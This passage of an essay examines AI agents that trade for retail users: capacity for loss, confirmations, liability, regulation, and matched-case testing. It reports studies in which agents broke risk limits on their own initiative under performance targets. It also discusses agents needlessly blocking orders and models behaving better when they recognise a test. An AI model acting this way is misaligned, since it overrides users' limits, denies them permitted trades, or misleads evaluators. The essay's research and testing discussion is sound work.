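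Questions can be worth asking even when most of the people who answer them are in no danger. Suppose an agent flags 28,800 orders, and 9,000 of those users can't afford the loss. If each question takes a minute, asking all of them takes 480 hours of users' time. If a fifth of the 9,000 then drop their orders, and 40 percent of those orders would have failed completely, the questions prevent 720 serious losses, or one for every 40 minutes of users' time. If only one in fifty drops the order, preventing each loss takes 400 minutes, which is still worthwhile if the loss would have been someone's rent. The real numbers are unknown, and a developer would have to measure them.

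Ana can't fully undo a trade, but she can make it easier to reverse. She might put in $2,500 a week for four weeks, so she can stop after a bad start. She could also add a stop-loss order, which tells the broker to sell if the price falls to a set level. An order set 20 percent below the purchase price would normally limit her loss to about $2,000, but the shares may open far below that level if bad news breaks overnight. An agent that books travel may only need to choose a refundable ticket.

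The agent should never delay an order that *reduces* risk. If Ana wants to sell a falling stock or pay off a loan, making her wait a day would not protect her. Delaying the purchase of an ordinary share costs little on average, because its price is about as likely to fall overnight as to rise. If a purchase has a real deadline, the agent can ask for confirmation immediately instead of waiting.

A past confirmation should count only for similar orders in similar circumstances. If Ben has twice confirmed that he understands the odds on $10,000 trades, the agent can stop repeating them. Ana's approval of ten $50 orders shouldn't count toward a $10,000 one, and a confirmation she gave while she had a steady job should lapse if she loses that job.

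The agent should decline only for reasons that the user's agreement can't remove. For example, she may have told it earlier never to touch the rent money, or the order may put her child's home at risk. Someone may be deceiving or threatening her, or she may lack the capacity to make this decision. The company may also have a published limit on what it will help with.

All this assumes that the user chose the trade. But Robinhood suggests that an agent in a Loop might "look for opportunities while you sleep." An agent that picks the investment and the stake is doing an adviser's work, and should treat capacity for loss as a firm limit. If Ana has never heard of the share the agent bought, she made no specific choice for it to respect.

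### Ana, Ben and Carla

The agent can handle Ben's case in a few seconds. A total loss would still leave him enough for 156 months of spending, so the agent tells him the chance of losing the whole stake, in case he has underestimated it, and places the order. If he made such a trade every week and lost the whole stake each time, he could make 38 trades before reaching his six-month reserve. The agent should mention his running total of losses long before that.

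A total loss would leave Ana with less than a three-month reserve even if a partner paid $1,500 of her monthly bills. The agent therefore tells her that the trade has a 40 percent chance of a total loss, which would leave her with $2,000, less than next month's bills. It asks what she would live on.

Her answer determines what should happen next. If she says the money is for a debt due in December, the agent can help her write to the lender. If she says she just thinks the stock will go up, the agent can offer to buy $4,500 worth. If she says she'd move in with her sister, the agent has learned something it couldn't have found in her bank data. If she still wants the full $10,000, the agent asks her to confirm the next morning, and she does.

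At that point the agent should place the order, unless it has one of the reasons to decline. She understands the trade, has had time to think and has answered the obvious question. The agent should not keep asking new questions as a way of refusing without saying so.

Carla loses money by leaving it where it is. She gives the agent no order that it could stop, so an agent that reacts only to orders will never do anything for her. Many people are in a similar position. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, puts the amount in low-interest accounts there at £300 billion.

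The agent can often help Carla without asking her to take investment risk. On the earnings call, Tenev said that Robinhood paid 3.5 percent on bank accounts for subscribers who have their wages deposited there. If Carla earned that rate for twenty years while prices rose by 3 percent a year, her $400,000 would grow to about $441,000 in today's money before tax, compared with $221,000 if it earned nothing. Rates will change, and American deposit insurance usually covers only $250,000 per person at each bank, so she should use at least two banks. The agent should show her this and let her decide. If she declines, it should drop the subject until something changes, because a monthly reminder would soon become pressure.

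A delay makes sense for the hospital technician who wants to resign after a bad shift. The agent can save her letter and schedule it for the morning, when someone at the hospital is more likely to read it anyway. It can also ask whether her visa and her family's insurance depend on the job. If she still wants to resign in the morning, the agent sends the letter.

### Small losses and too many warnings

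Checks on individual orders miss losses that build up slowly. Suppose Ana loses $30 every trading day. No single loss is worth interrupting her for, but after 150 trading days she has lost $4,500 and, if she has added nothing to her savings, is down to her three-month reserve. An agent that asked about each trade would interrupt her 150 times. One that asked each time she lost another quarter of the $4,500 would interrupt her four times, about 38 trading days apart, and each time she would have a real decision to make.

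The total should include money still at risk as well as money already lost. One of Robinhood's example instructions is to buy $100 of a stock every time it falls by 2 percent or more in a day. Forty such days would put $4,000 into a stock that keeps falling, without a single large order. Automations in the employee test could run as often as once a minute. If each run placed one order, an automation would place 390 orders in a normal trading day.

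Too many approval prompts can also make the important one useless. A person who has approved forty-nine harmless orders is likely to approve the fiftieth without reading it, or to turn approvals off, which removes all the checks at once. Robinhood warns its employee testers that when automated or autonomous trading is on, they may not see quotes, disclosures or confirmations they would see if they placed the trade themselves.

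Developers could avoid this by separating routine approvals from a check on the reserve. Ana could let her agent trade within her $4,500 without asking and still hear from it before it risked the rent. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists a tool that simulates an order and returns warnings before the agent places it. A warning about the reserve could appear at the same point if the customer had supplied the figures.

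A user can try to get past the check by changing those figures. If Ana reports $500 a month of essential spending instead of $2,500, the formula lets her lose $10,500 and her order passes. She may be lying, or her spending may really have dropped because she moved in with her sister. The agent can ask what changed, compare the new figure with any payments it can see, and keep using the old one until the next day. A change that lowers the limit can take effect at once, since few people would overstate their expenses to trade less.

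Users have less reason to lie when the agent's response is mild. Ana gains little by inventing a lower rent if telling the truth only means answering one question and waiting overnight. If the truth would lose her the trade, she has a strong reason to invent one, and the agent will then have worse information about her the next time. She should also be able to correct the agent's mistakes, as in the employee test, where users can ask to see and correct the agent's memory of their account and past conversations. A dated record of changes would allow corrections while preventing a new figure from erasing the old one minutes before a large order.

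### What model developers ask of their models

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and to care about their long-term wellbeing. When these conflict over something legal that endangers only the user, Claude should generally err on the side of the user's autonomy. It should be especially careful before destructive actions, since that is when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile. If it declines part of a task, it should say so and not pass off a weaker result as its best.

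OpenAI takes a similar approach in its Model Spec. A model may politely push back when a request works against the user's long-term goals, but it should respect the user's final decision. When it acts in the outside world, it should limit side effects and check with the user before potentially costly actions.

Under either set of rules, an agent could warn Ana, ask her to confirm and then place the order. Neither would let it change the order to $1,000 without telling her. If she has a daughter at home, the loss could hurt her daughter too, so Anthropic's preference for autonomy applies less clearly.

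Recognizing that an action needs confirmation is harder. Deleting every file in a folder looks destructive, but buying $10,000 of a listed stock looks ordinary until someone compares it with Ana's savings. Neither company has set a percentage of a user's savings above which an order counts as costly. Published rules also describe how a company wants its models to behave, so they are weaker evidence of actual behavior than a test.

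Brokerages can complicate this further, because both developers let businesses restrict what a model does in their products. A brokerage could tell its agent never to comment on whether a trade suits a customer. It might have a legal reason to do so, since an agent that asks about rent and suggests a smaller trade looks more like an adviser, and advisers have more duties. The rules could therefore discourage a brokerage from letting its agent ask Ana about her rent, which is the question that would help her most.

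### Who is responsible for the loss

Under its terms, Robinhood accepts no responsibility for losses from an agent's decisions and makes customers responsible for monitoring the agent. PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026) notes that these terms apply even when approvals are off. The employee agreement also makes testers solely responsible for judging whether an investment is suitable. Turning the agent off prevents new orders but does not cancel orders Robinhood has already received.

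It is reasonable to leave Ana with the loss on a trade she understood and confirmed, but much less so when an agent misreads "$100" as "$10,000" or makes many small trades that together use up her rent money. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Ana can easily avoid a trade she has thought about. But to protect herself from the agent's mistakes, she and every other user would have to watch it constantly, while a developer can fix a misreading or add a running total once for all of them.

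Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that developers owe users a duty of care, which fits this division. The duty would require a developer to test for foreseeable errors, warn accurately, and build an agent that takes into account any information it has about a user's rent. The developer would not have to pay for every losing trade.

American law has not settled how far brokers share that responsibility. Regulation Best Interest doesn't cover an order in which Ana names the share and the amount herself. If she tells an agent to find her a good trade, the agent's choice looks much more like a recommendation, though it may not be one from the broker. According to Roberts, Robinhood says that hosting agents is not financial advice and compares following one to asking the internet or a friend. But a friend doesn't usually have permission to trade in someone's account.

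Foster and Sherman (2026) and other House Democrats raised these issues in a June 23 letter to SEC chairman Paul Atkins. They warned that a model without proper context may fail to understand an investor's finances, risk tolerance or need for cash.

The lawmakers asked thirteen questions and requested answers by July 31. Several are relevant to Ana's trade. The lawmakers asked whether the SEC had required or recommended limits on funding or order size, and whether a customer's use of an outside agent changes the broker's duties. They also asked what liability AI developers have, when developers must register as brokers or advisers, and whether agents must act in the user's best interest. A funding limit could protect a customer more than a separate balance does if it depended on what the customer can afford, but the lawmakers do not propose a formula in the letter.

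The blog post *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) reports that no public reply had appeared by August 13. The SEC did not have to answer the letter, because it was a request from members of the minority party. According to the post, Atkins said in a May speech that regulated firms remain responsible for the results of the tools they deploy. That principle covers a brokerage that builds its own agent, but it is harder to apply when the broker supplies the account, another company supplies the model and the customer connects the two. Robinhood's newer in-app agents are closer to the first case, because Robinhood provides the tools and interface as well as the account, even though other companies make the models.

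The United States does not seem close to setting detailed limits. Atkins (2026), in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, pointed approvingly to the late 1990s, when the SEC gave electronic trading systems room to innovate after several years of case-by-case letters. In October the SEC's director of investment management told advisers not to wait for guidance on AI, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026). That leaves advisory firms to apply their existing duties, but it doesn't settle what a broker owes a customer who uses her own agent.

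Mills's review, published in July 2026, gives more attention to how people delegate and describes five roles for the human. An *operator* uses AI as a tool, and a *collaborator* plans and acts with it. In the role that Mills calls *consultant*, the AI recommends and the human decides. An *approver* authorizes actions that the AI has prepared, and an *observer* watches the AI act continuously within agreed limits. Ana would be an approver with confirmations on and an observer with them off. Mills argues that as people move toward observing, the difficult questions become those of consent, accountability and redress.

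One in five UK adults is already open to letting AI make decisions for them, and demand is strongest for complex or high-stakes matters such as debt, pensions and investments. About 26 percent trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, but few realize that the formal routes to compensation will not apply. Someone who loses money after following a regulated adviser can complain to the financial ombudsman service, but usually can't if the identical advice came from a general chatbot.

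Mills finds the overall regulatory framework sound and does not recommend rushing to write new rules. The seven main recommendations include securing and adapting the boundary of what the FCA regulates, building the foundations for agents that handle money, and creating a trusted public service to help people with financial decisions. Mills also wants consumers to be able to oversee, understand and challenge what AI does for them. The FCA's board and executives will decide what to adopt. The limits in the observer role will protect people like Ana only if somebody checks those limits against what each person can afford, because users can agree to reckless limits as easily as to reckless trades.

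Redress also depends on good records. When a trade looks wrong, Robinhood offers to compare what the customer asked for with what the agent did. That comparison would reveal an extra zero in an order, but Ana's agent did exactly what she asked. To judge her complaint, an investigator would also need to know what information the agent had about her savings and bills, what it told her about the loss, and how she replied. An agent can store those facts with each large order without keeping her whole payment history. Ana also needs a person to send the complaint to. In the employee test, Robinhood tells users not to complain through the agent's chat, because the agent will not log the complaint or pass it on.

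## How agents can be tested

If an agent places Ana's order, that alone doesn't show whether it weighed her savings and accepted her answer or never looked at her balance. A tester can find out by giving the agent many orders from invented users who differ in one respect at a time and comparing what it does.

### Building matched cases

The tester has every user give the agent the same task, such as "Invest up to $10,000 of my savings as you think best." Half of the users have Ana's finances and half have Ben's. In each half, some users add that they would accept losing all of it, and others that they accept no risk. Their names, ages, jobs and other wording stay the same. An open-ended task works better than a specific trade, because Carla would never order a speculative trade.

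This produces Ana, Ben, Carla and a fourth user who has Ana's savings and Carla's caution. The table shows how much money two imaginary agents would put at risk for each user. The first agent treats capacity for loss as a ceiling, with a three-month reserve, and the second averages capacity for loss with risk tolerance.

| User | Ceiling | Averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: small savings, accepts the loss | $4,500 | $5,000 |
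| Ben: large savings, accepts the loss | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Carla: large savings, accepts no risk | $0 | $5,000 |
| Fourth user: small savings, accepts no risk | $0 | $0 |

A tester who used only Ana and Ben could hardly tell these agents apart, but Carla's case makes the difference clear. For willing users, better finances add $5,500 to the amount at risk under the ceiling and $5,000 under averaging. For cautious users, they add nothing under the ceiling but still add $5,000 under averaging. The tester should therefore measure the effect of finances separately for willing and cautious users.

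Testers should change as little as possible between versions of a case. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) ran 176 tasks from a test of harmful agent behavior with a short description of the user, a project coordinator who likes movies. A second version added only a mention of a mental health condition to the description. A third version with an irrelevant extra sentence, perhaps about owning a bicycle, would show whether adding any text at all affects the result. Testers should also run identical cases twice, as Bakshi and colleagues did, to see how much the agent's behavior varies at random.

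It also helps to vary the user's savings in steps. A user who spends $2,500 a month and keeps a three-month reserve needs $17,500 in savings to afford a $10,000 loss, so a good agent should change its behavior at around that figure. If the tester then divides every amount by ten, the agent should make the same decisions. An agent that blocks the original orders but allows the smaller ones is reacting to the size of the order, not to what the user can afford.

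### Facts the agent is told, can find or must ask for

The agent should act in a simulated brokerage account, with fake money and realistic bank records, because its actions may differ from its advice. Ling, Han and Wang (2026) tested eight models this way in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*. Their software records each trade an agent makes and each price or wage it sets, and a program checks most of these actions against a numerical limit.

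The tester should try each way the agent might learn about Ana's finances. The prompt can state her savings and bills, or the agent may have to open her bank records to find them. An important fact, such as the $3,000 she owes her brother, can also be missing from the records, so that the agent has to ask. If the agent protects Ana when the prompt states the figures but not when they are in her records, its developer needs to improve how it looks for information. The tester can check the log to see whether the agent opened the records and ignored them or never opened them.

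Models can easily miss facts about a user that are in the chat history. In *PSG-Agent*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) built about 2,900 cases in areas such as finance, medicine and careers, where the right decision depends on who is asking. With only the request to go on, GPT-4o caught 24.8 percent of the requests it should have refused. Adding a chat history written to reflect the user's situation left the rate almost unchanged, at 24.6 percent. A system that first extracted a profile from the history and then wrote safety rules for that user caught 61.6 percent.

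An agent that looks for clues about a user can also guess wrong. *UserToolBench* (2026), which tests how well models use tools to make personal decisions for a user whose profile is hidden, warns that models may infer too much about sensitive traits and act without enough confirmation. Tests should therefore include a user whose records are misleading, such as one with $2,000 in the account the agent can see and $300,000 at another bank. A good agent would ask about other savings before treating this person as poor.

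### Pressure, losing streaks and other areas of life

Next, the tester makes the user insist. After the agent's first reply, a scripted Ana says she has done her research and wants the order placed now. The agent fails if it gives in before telling her what a loss would leave her with, or if it keeps objecting after she has seen the figures, slept on them and confirmed. In another version, she adds relevant information, such as that she could live with her sister, and the agent should take it into account.

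A user's enthusiasm alone can affect a model's advice. *CURATe* (Alberts, Lupu and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models in conversations where a user mentions something like a severe allergy and later asks about an activity that it would make dangerous. Rewording an excited question neutrally raised the average pass rate from 47.8 to 55.3 percent in one set of cases. Other people's wishes had a larger effect. The pass rate fell from 75.1 percent when only the user was involved to 43.2 percent when three companions were keen on the activity.

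A test that uses only insistent users could miss a worse problem, which is that agents may break risk limits without being asked. In some of Ling and colleagues' cases, an agent managed a portfolio with a limit on how much it could put in one risky asset. None of the eight models exceeded the limit when the user asked them to. When they had only a target for returns and nobody asked them to break a rule, two models exceeded the limit in 92 and 94 percent of their actions, and two more did so in over 30 percent. An agent that would question Ana's $10,000 order might therefore risk the same money on its own initiative if she asked it to double her savings by December.

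Some failures appear only over time. Ling and colleagues also ran agents for 30 periods, with a memory of earlier periods and a rising performance target. In a matched control, the target stayed the same. Some agents followed the rules at first but began to break them as the target rose.

For Ana's agent, the pressure could come from losses. If each trade has a 40 percent chance of total loss, only about 6 in 100 random runs will begin with three total losses, so the tester should script those losses. After three losses of $1,500, Ana is down to her $7,500 reserve, and the agent should not place a fourth such order without asking her. The control is the same account without the losses. The tester still needs random runs to estimate how often the agent would use up someone's reserve in practice.

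The test should also cover decisions outside finance, with a different reserve for each:

| Area | Request | Could absorb a bad result | Could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Buy a common painkiller | Healthy adult | Takes blood thinners |
| Travel | Book a cheap flight with a 45-minute connection | On vacation | Traveling to a scheduled operation |
| Employment | Send a resignation letter tonight | Citizen insured through a spouse | Visa and family insurance depend on the job |

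The painkiller example comes from Wu and colleagues. It differs from the others because the buyer may not know about the danger, so one sentence from the agent might be enough to resolve the problem.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Response to capacity for loss | Difference in orders placed, or money put at risk, between users who differ only in their finances |
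| Response to risk tolerance | The same difference between users who differ only in what they say about risk |
| Harmful compliance | Share of orders the agent places although a total loss would break into the reserve |
| Needless interference | Share of orders from users who can afford the loss that the agent declines, shrinks or holds up |
| Fact-finding | Share of cases in which the agent looks up or asks for a missing fact before acting |
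| Disclosure | Share of the agent's changes to orders that it tells the user about |
| Ruin | Share of long runs in which savings fall below the reserve |

The tester should separate cases of harmful compliance where the agent placed the order immediately from those where Ana confirmed it after seeing how much she would have left if she lost. The agent may have done all it should in the second case, but not in the first. The tester should also record which of the milder responses the agent chose.

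Tests need a separate category for agents that do nothing, because an agent that crashes on every order shows no harmful compliance. Ling and colleagues leave such cases out of their violation rate and report them separately.

In an invented example, a tester gives an agent 100 orders from users like Ana and the same 100 orders from users like Ben. All of the users say they accept the loss.

| | Orders placed | Orders not placed |
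|---|---|---|
| Users like Ana | 90 | 10 |
| Users like Ben | 92 | 8 |

The agent carries out 90 percent of orders from people who can't afford them (harmful compliance) and stops 8 percent of orders from people who can (needless interference). Since it stops only 10 percent of orders in the first group, users' finances change its decisions by just 2 percentage points.

Even the 2-point effect may be due to chance. If the orders are independent, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, and the tester would need at least 1,600 orders from each group to detect a real 2-point effect. Testing that many is affordable with simple questions, since Bakshi and colleagues paid about $98 for 47,264 requests, but long runs in a simulated account would cost more.

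The matched pairs contain more information than the totals. The agent might have placed both orders in 90 pairs, only Ben's in 2 and neither in 8. Or it might have placed both in 82 pairs, only Ben's in 10 and only Ana's in 8. The totals are the same, but in the second case the agent treated 18 pairs differently and got the direction wrong in 8 of them.

Now suppose the tester wants a single score and counts it as correct to stop an order from someone like Ana or to place one from someone like Ben. The invented agent gets 10 + 92 = 102 decisions right out of 200, or 51 percent. If an agent places *a* percent of the first group's orders and *b* percent of the second's, its score is

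½[(100 − a) + b] = 50 + ½(b − a).

The score depends only on the difference between *a* and *b*, so it hides how high either of them is. Two more invented agents show why that matters:

| | Harmful compliance | Needless interference | Response to capacity for loss | Single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive agent | 58% | 2% | 40 points | 70% |
| Strict agent | 2% | 58% | 40 points | 70% |

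The permissive agent lets most people like Ana risk their rent money, while the strict one turns away most people like Ben. A single score is even more misleading with a realistic mix of users. If only 1 percent of users can't afford the order, an agent that places every order without checking is right 99 percent of the time.

### What tests of user-specific safety have found

Something close to the invented result has already happened. U-SafeBench, which In, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe in *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?*, contains 1,507 requests that would be harmful only for a user with a particular medical condition or criminal record. For comparison, it has 429 requests made by swapping in an ordinary profile, such as a healthy man with no criminal record. The researchers report how often models refused the first kind and fulfilled the second. Turning the refusals into fulfillments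 makes the two comparable:

| | Fulfilled when harmful for the user | Fulfilled for an ordinary user | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 18 models | 81.4% | 81.6% | 0.2 points |
| GPT-4o | 68.1% | 80.0% | 11.9 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2% | 69.5% | 33.3 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, told to list the user's risks first | 16.5% | 74.6% | 58.1 points |

On average, the user's profile made almost no difference. The comparison is rough, because the two sets differ in size and swapping the profile can change a user's health, sex and criminal record at once. The models are also old now. But the last row shows that a model can become safer and more helpful at the same time, so some of the trade-off is avoidable. The models did much worse when they had to act, refusing 43.1 percent of harmful questions but only 9.9 percent of harmful instructions to agents, such as purchases.

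In and colleagues combine safety and helpfulness scores using the harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. This penalizes an agent that refuses everyone or no one, but an agent with 40 percent safety and 80 percent helpfulness scores the same as one with the figures reversed.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about health and money. Another model graded the safety of each answer for a generic user, then graded it again after seeing a profile of the person receiving it. For highly vulnerable users, the average score fell from 5 out of 7 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For the least vulnerable, it stayed the same or rose slightly. A grader who doesn't know about Ana's rent will therefore tend to pass advice that could harm her.

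Kempermann and colleagues then added up to five facts about the user to each question. For highly vulnerable users, the score rose to almost 4, still leaving a gap of about a point. The facts that professionals thought most relevant helped about as much as those that users said they would mention, because the two lists were nearly the same. The PENGUIN benchmark (2025) found a larger benefit, with safety scores 43.2 percent higher on average when six models were given the user's background.

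More background on a user can also make an agent less careful. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) tests agents that remember many harmless conversations with a user, because these memories can make a model mistake a harmful request for a legitimate one. Months of cheerful talk about trading might make Ana's $10,000 order look routine.

All of these tests leave out something that matters for Ana. U-SafeBench has no financial profiles. CURATe has no users for whom the activity would be safe, so an agent that warned everybody would pass. Ling and colleagues' agents trade, but the matched cases vary the source of the pressure but not the user's savings. Wu and colleagues include finance but label each request only "allow" or "refuse," and U-SafeBench sorts every reply as refusal or fulfillment. An agent that warned Ana, waited overnight and then placed the order would count as having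 simply complied. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) criticizes this choice between safety and autonomy for leaving the responses in between largely unspecified.

### Deciding what the right answer is

Before calling an agent's decision harmful or needless, a tester needs a standard for what the agent should have done. The test's result depends heavily on that standard. For example, one U-SafeBench case treats helping a user with depression buy margarita ingredients as unsafe, so an agent can pass only by refusing, which many people with depression would find insulting.

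A panel of experts could set the standard, but its members' own risk tolerance would influence it. In Wu and colleagues' check of 200 cases, annotators rated 86 percent of the decisions as high quality and the rest as medium. But only one person rated each case, so the rate of disagreement is unknown, and the annotators were experts in AI safety, not in finance or medicine. A better panel would have several advisers judge each case and would report the range of their answers. Keeping only the cases on which everyone agrees would make scoring less ambiguous, but it would remove the difficult cases.

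Legal standards are public, and software can often check whether an agent meets them. Ling and colleagues took their numerical limits from documented regulations. But the law differs between countries and sets only a minimum. An agent that placed Ana's order for listed shares without looking at her savings could pass a test based on the European rules for execution-only orders.

Testers could also ask users months later whether the agent did right. This takes users' own values seriously, but the result of the trade will influence their answers. If 100 people like Ana make a trade with a 40 percent chance of total loss, about 60 will escape that loss and may well praise the agent for placing the order. Those who lost their homes may be the hardest to reach. *Position* (2026), which argues for designing language models around users' well-being, accepts that follow-ups can be biased, sparse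 and intrusive, and recommends collecting only a little information from people who opt in. Testers could reduce the effect of luck by asking users the next day, before anyone knows how the trade turned out.

Finally, the tester can check only whether the agent's decisions depend on the right facts, without choosing a right answer, as *One Size Fits None* did. Consistency alone is too weak a standard. An agent that refuses every order is perfectly consistent, and one that risks more of Ana's money than Ben's responds to their finances, but in the wrong direction.

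Testers can avoid much of this problem by specifying which way the agent's answers should differ in each comparison. Advisers may disagree about whether Ana can afford to lose $4,500 or nothing, but few would say that she can afford to lose more than Ben, or that an agent should take more risk for Carla than for Ben. A tester can treat any reversal of these orderings as a failure without settling how large the reserve should be, and then report harmful compliance under both a three-month and a six-month reserve. Testers should fix the rules before seeing any results, as Bakshi and colleagues did for their test of a clarifying question, so that nobody can choose the reserve that makes an agent look good.

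### Simulated users and graders

Scripted users make the cases comparable, but they answer more clearly than real people, who may ignore the question, lie about the rent or reply "whatever you think." A language model playing Ana can vary its answers more, but it may also be more patient and easier to persuade than she is, which would make the agent's warnings look more effective than they are. Testers should include evasive and irritable users. They should also compare a sample of the simulated conversations with real ones, because a simulation can't reproduce how it feels to risk next month's rent.

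Language models that grade the results make mistakes too. In Alberts and colleagues' study, the grader was Llama 3.1 405B, which also had the highest average score of the ten models it graded. That may be a coincidence, but a model from another developer would have been a safer choice. Ling and colleagues' grader agreed with people on 89 percent of decisions overall, but on only 77 percent of those about whether an agent had played down bad news, and most of its errors there were cases it missed. Testers should be especially careful when they measure disclosure, because a grader might pass an agent that mentions a change to Ana's order only in vague terms. The account log shows whether the agent changed the order, so that is easier to establish.

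A capable model may also realize that the account is fake and behave better than usual. Comparing Ana with Ben does not remove this problem, because if Ana's order for 83 percent of her savings looks like a test and Ben's order does not, the model will be more careful only with Ana. The comparison will then overstate how strongly the model responds to capacity for loss. Realistic records with odd amounts and old transactions make the test harder to recognize. A tester can also add a sentence saying that the account is a simulation and see whether the agent's behavior changes. The best check is to run the agent on real past orders, with the customers' permission and without letting the agent trade, and compare its decisions with those in the test.

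### Bias by age and wealth

The same method can reveal unfair treatment if the tester keeps the finances fixed and changes only the user's age, sex or name. Age may reasonably affect how an agent invests a pension, but it should not affect whether the agent thinks a user with $2,000 left can pay a $2,500 bill.

A difference between group averages does not show what caused it. In Bakshi and colleagues' audit, changing only the risk answer shifted the advice by an average of 17.1 percentage points for the poorest third of households and 11.2 points for the richest third. But the poorer households were also younger, and the researchers found no clear effect of wealth after accounting for age, income and education.

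Wealth needs special care because the agent is supposed to respond to finances, but it should respond to the danger of the loss and not to whether the user seems poor. Someone with $20,000 in savings who wants to risk $1,000 would still have 7.6 months of spending after a total loss. If the agent questions that person more often than it questions Ben, it is treating modest savings as a sign of poor judgment. Conversely, a user with $400,000 in savings and $395,000 in debts due this month can't afford a $10,000 loss. An agent that places this order without a question has probably considered only the large balance.
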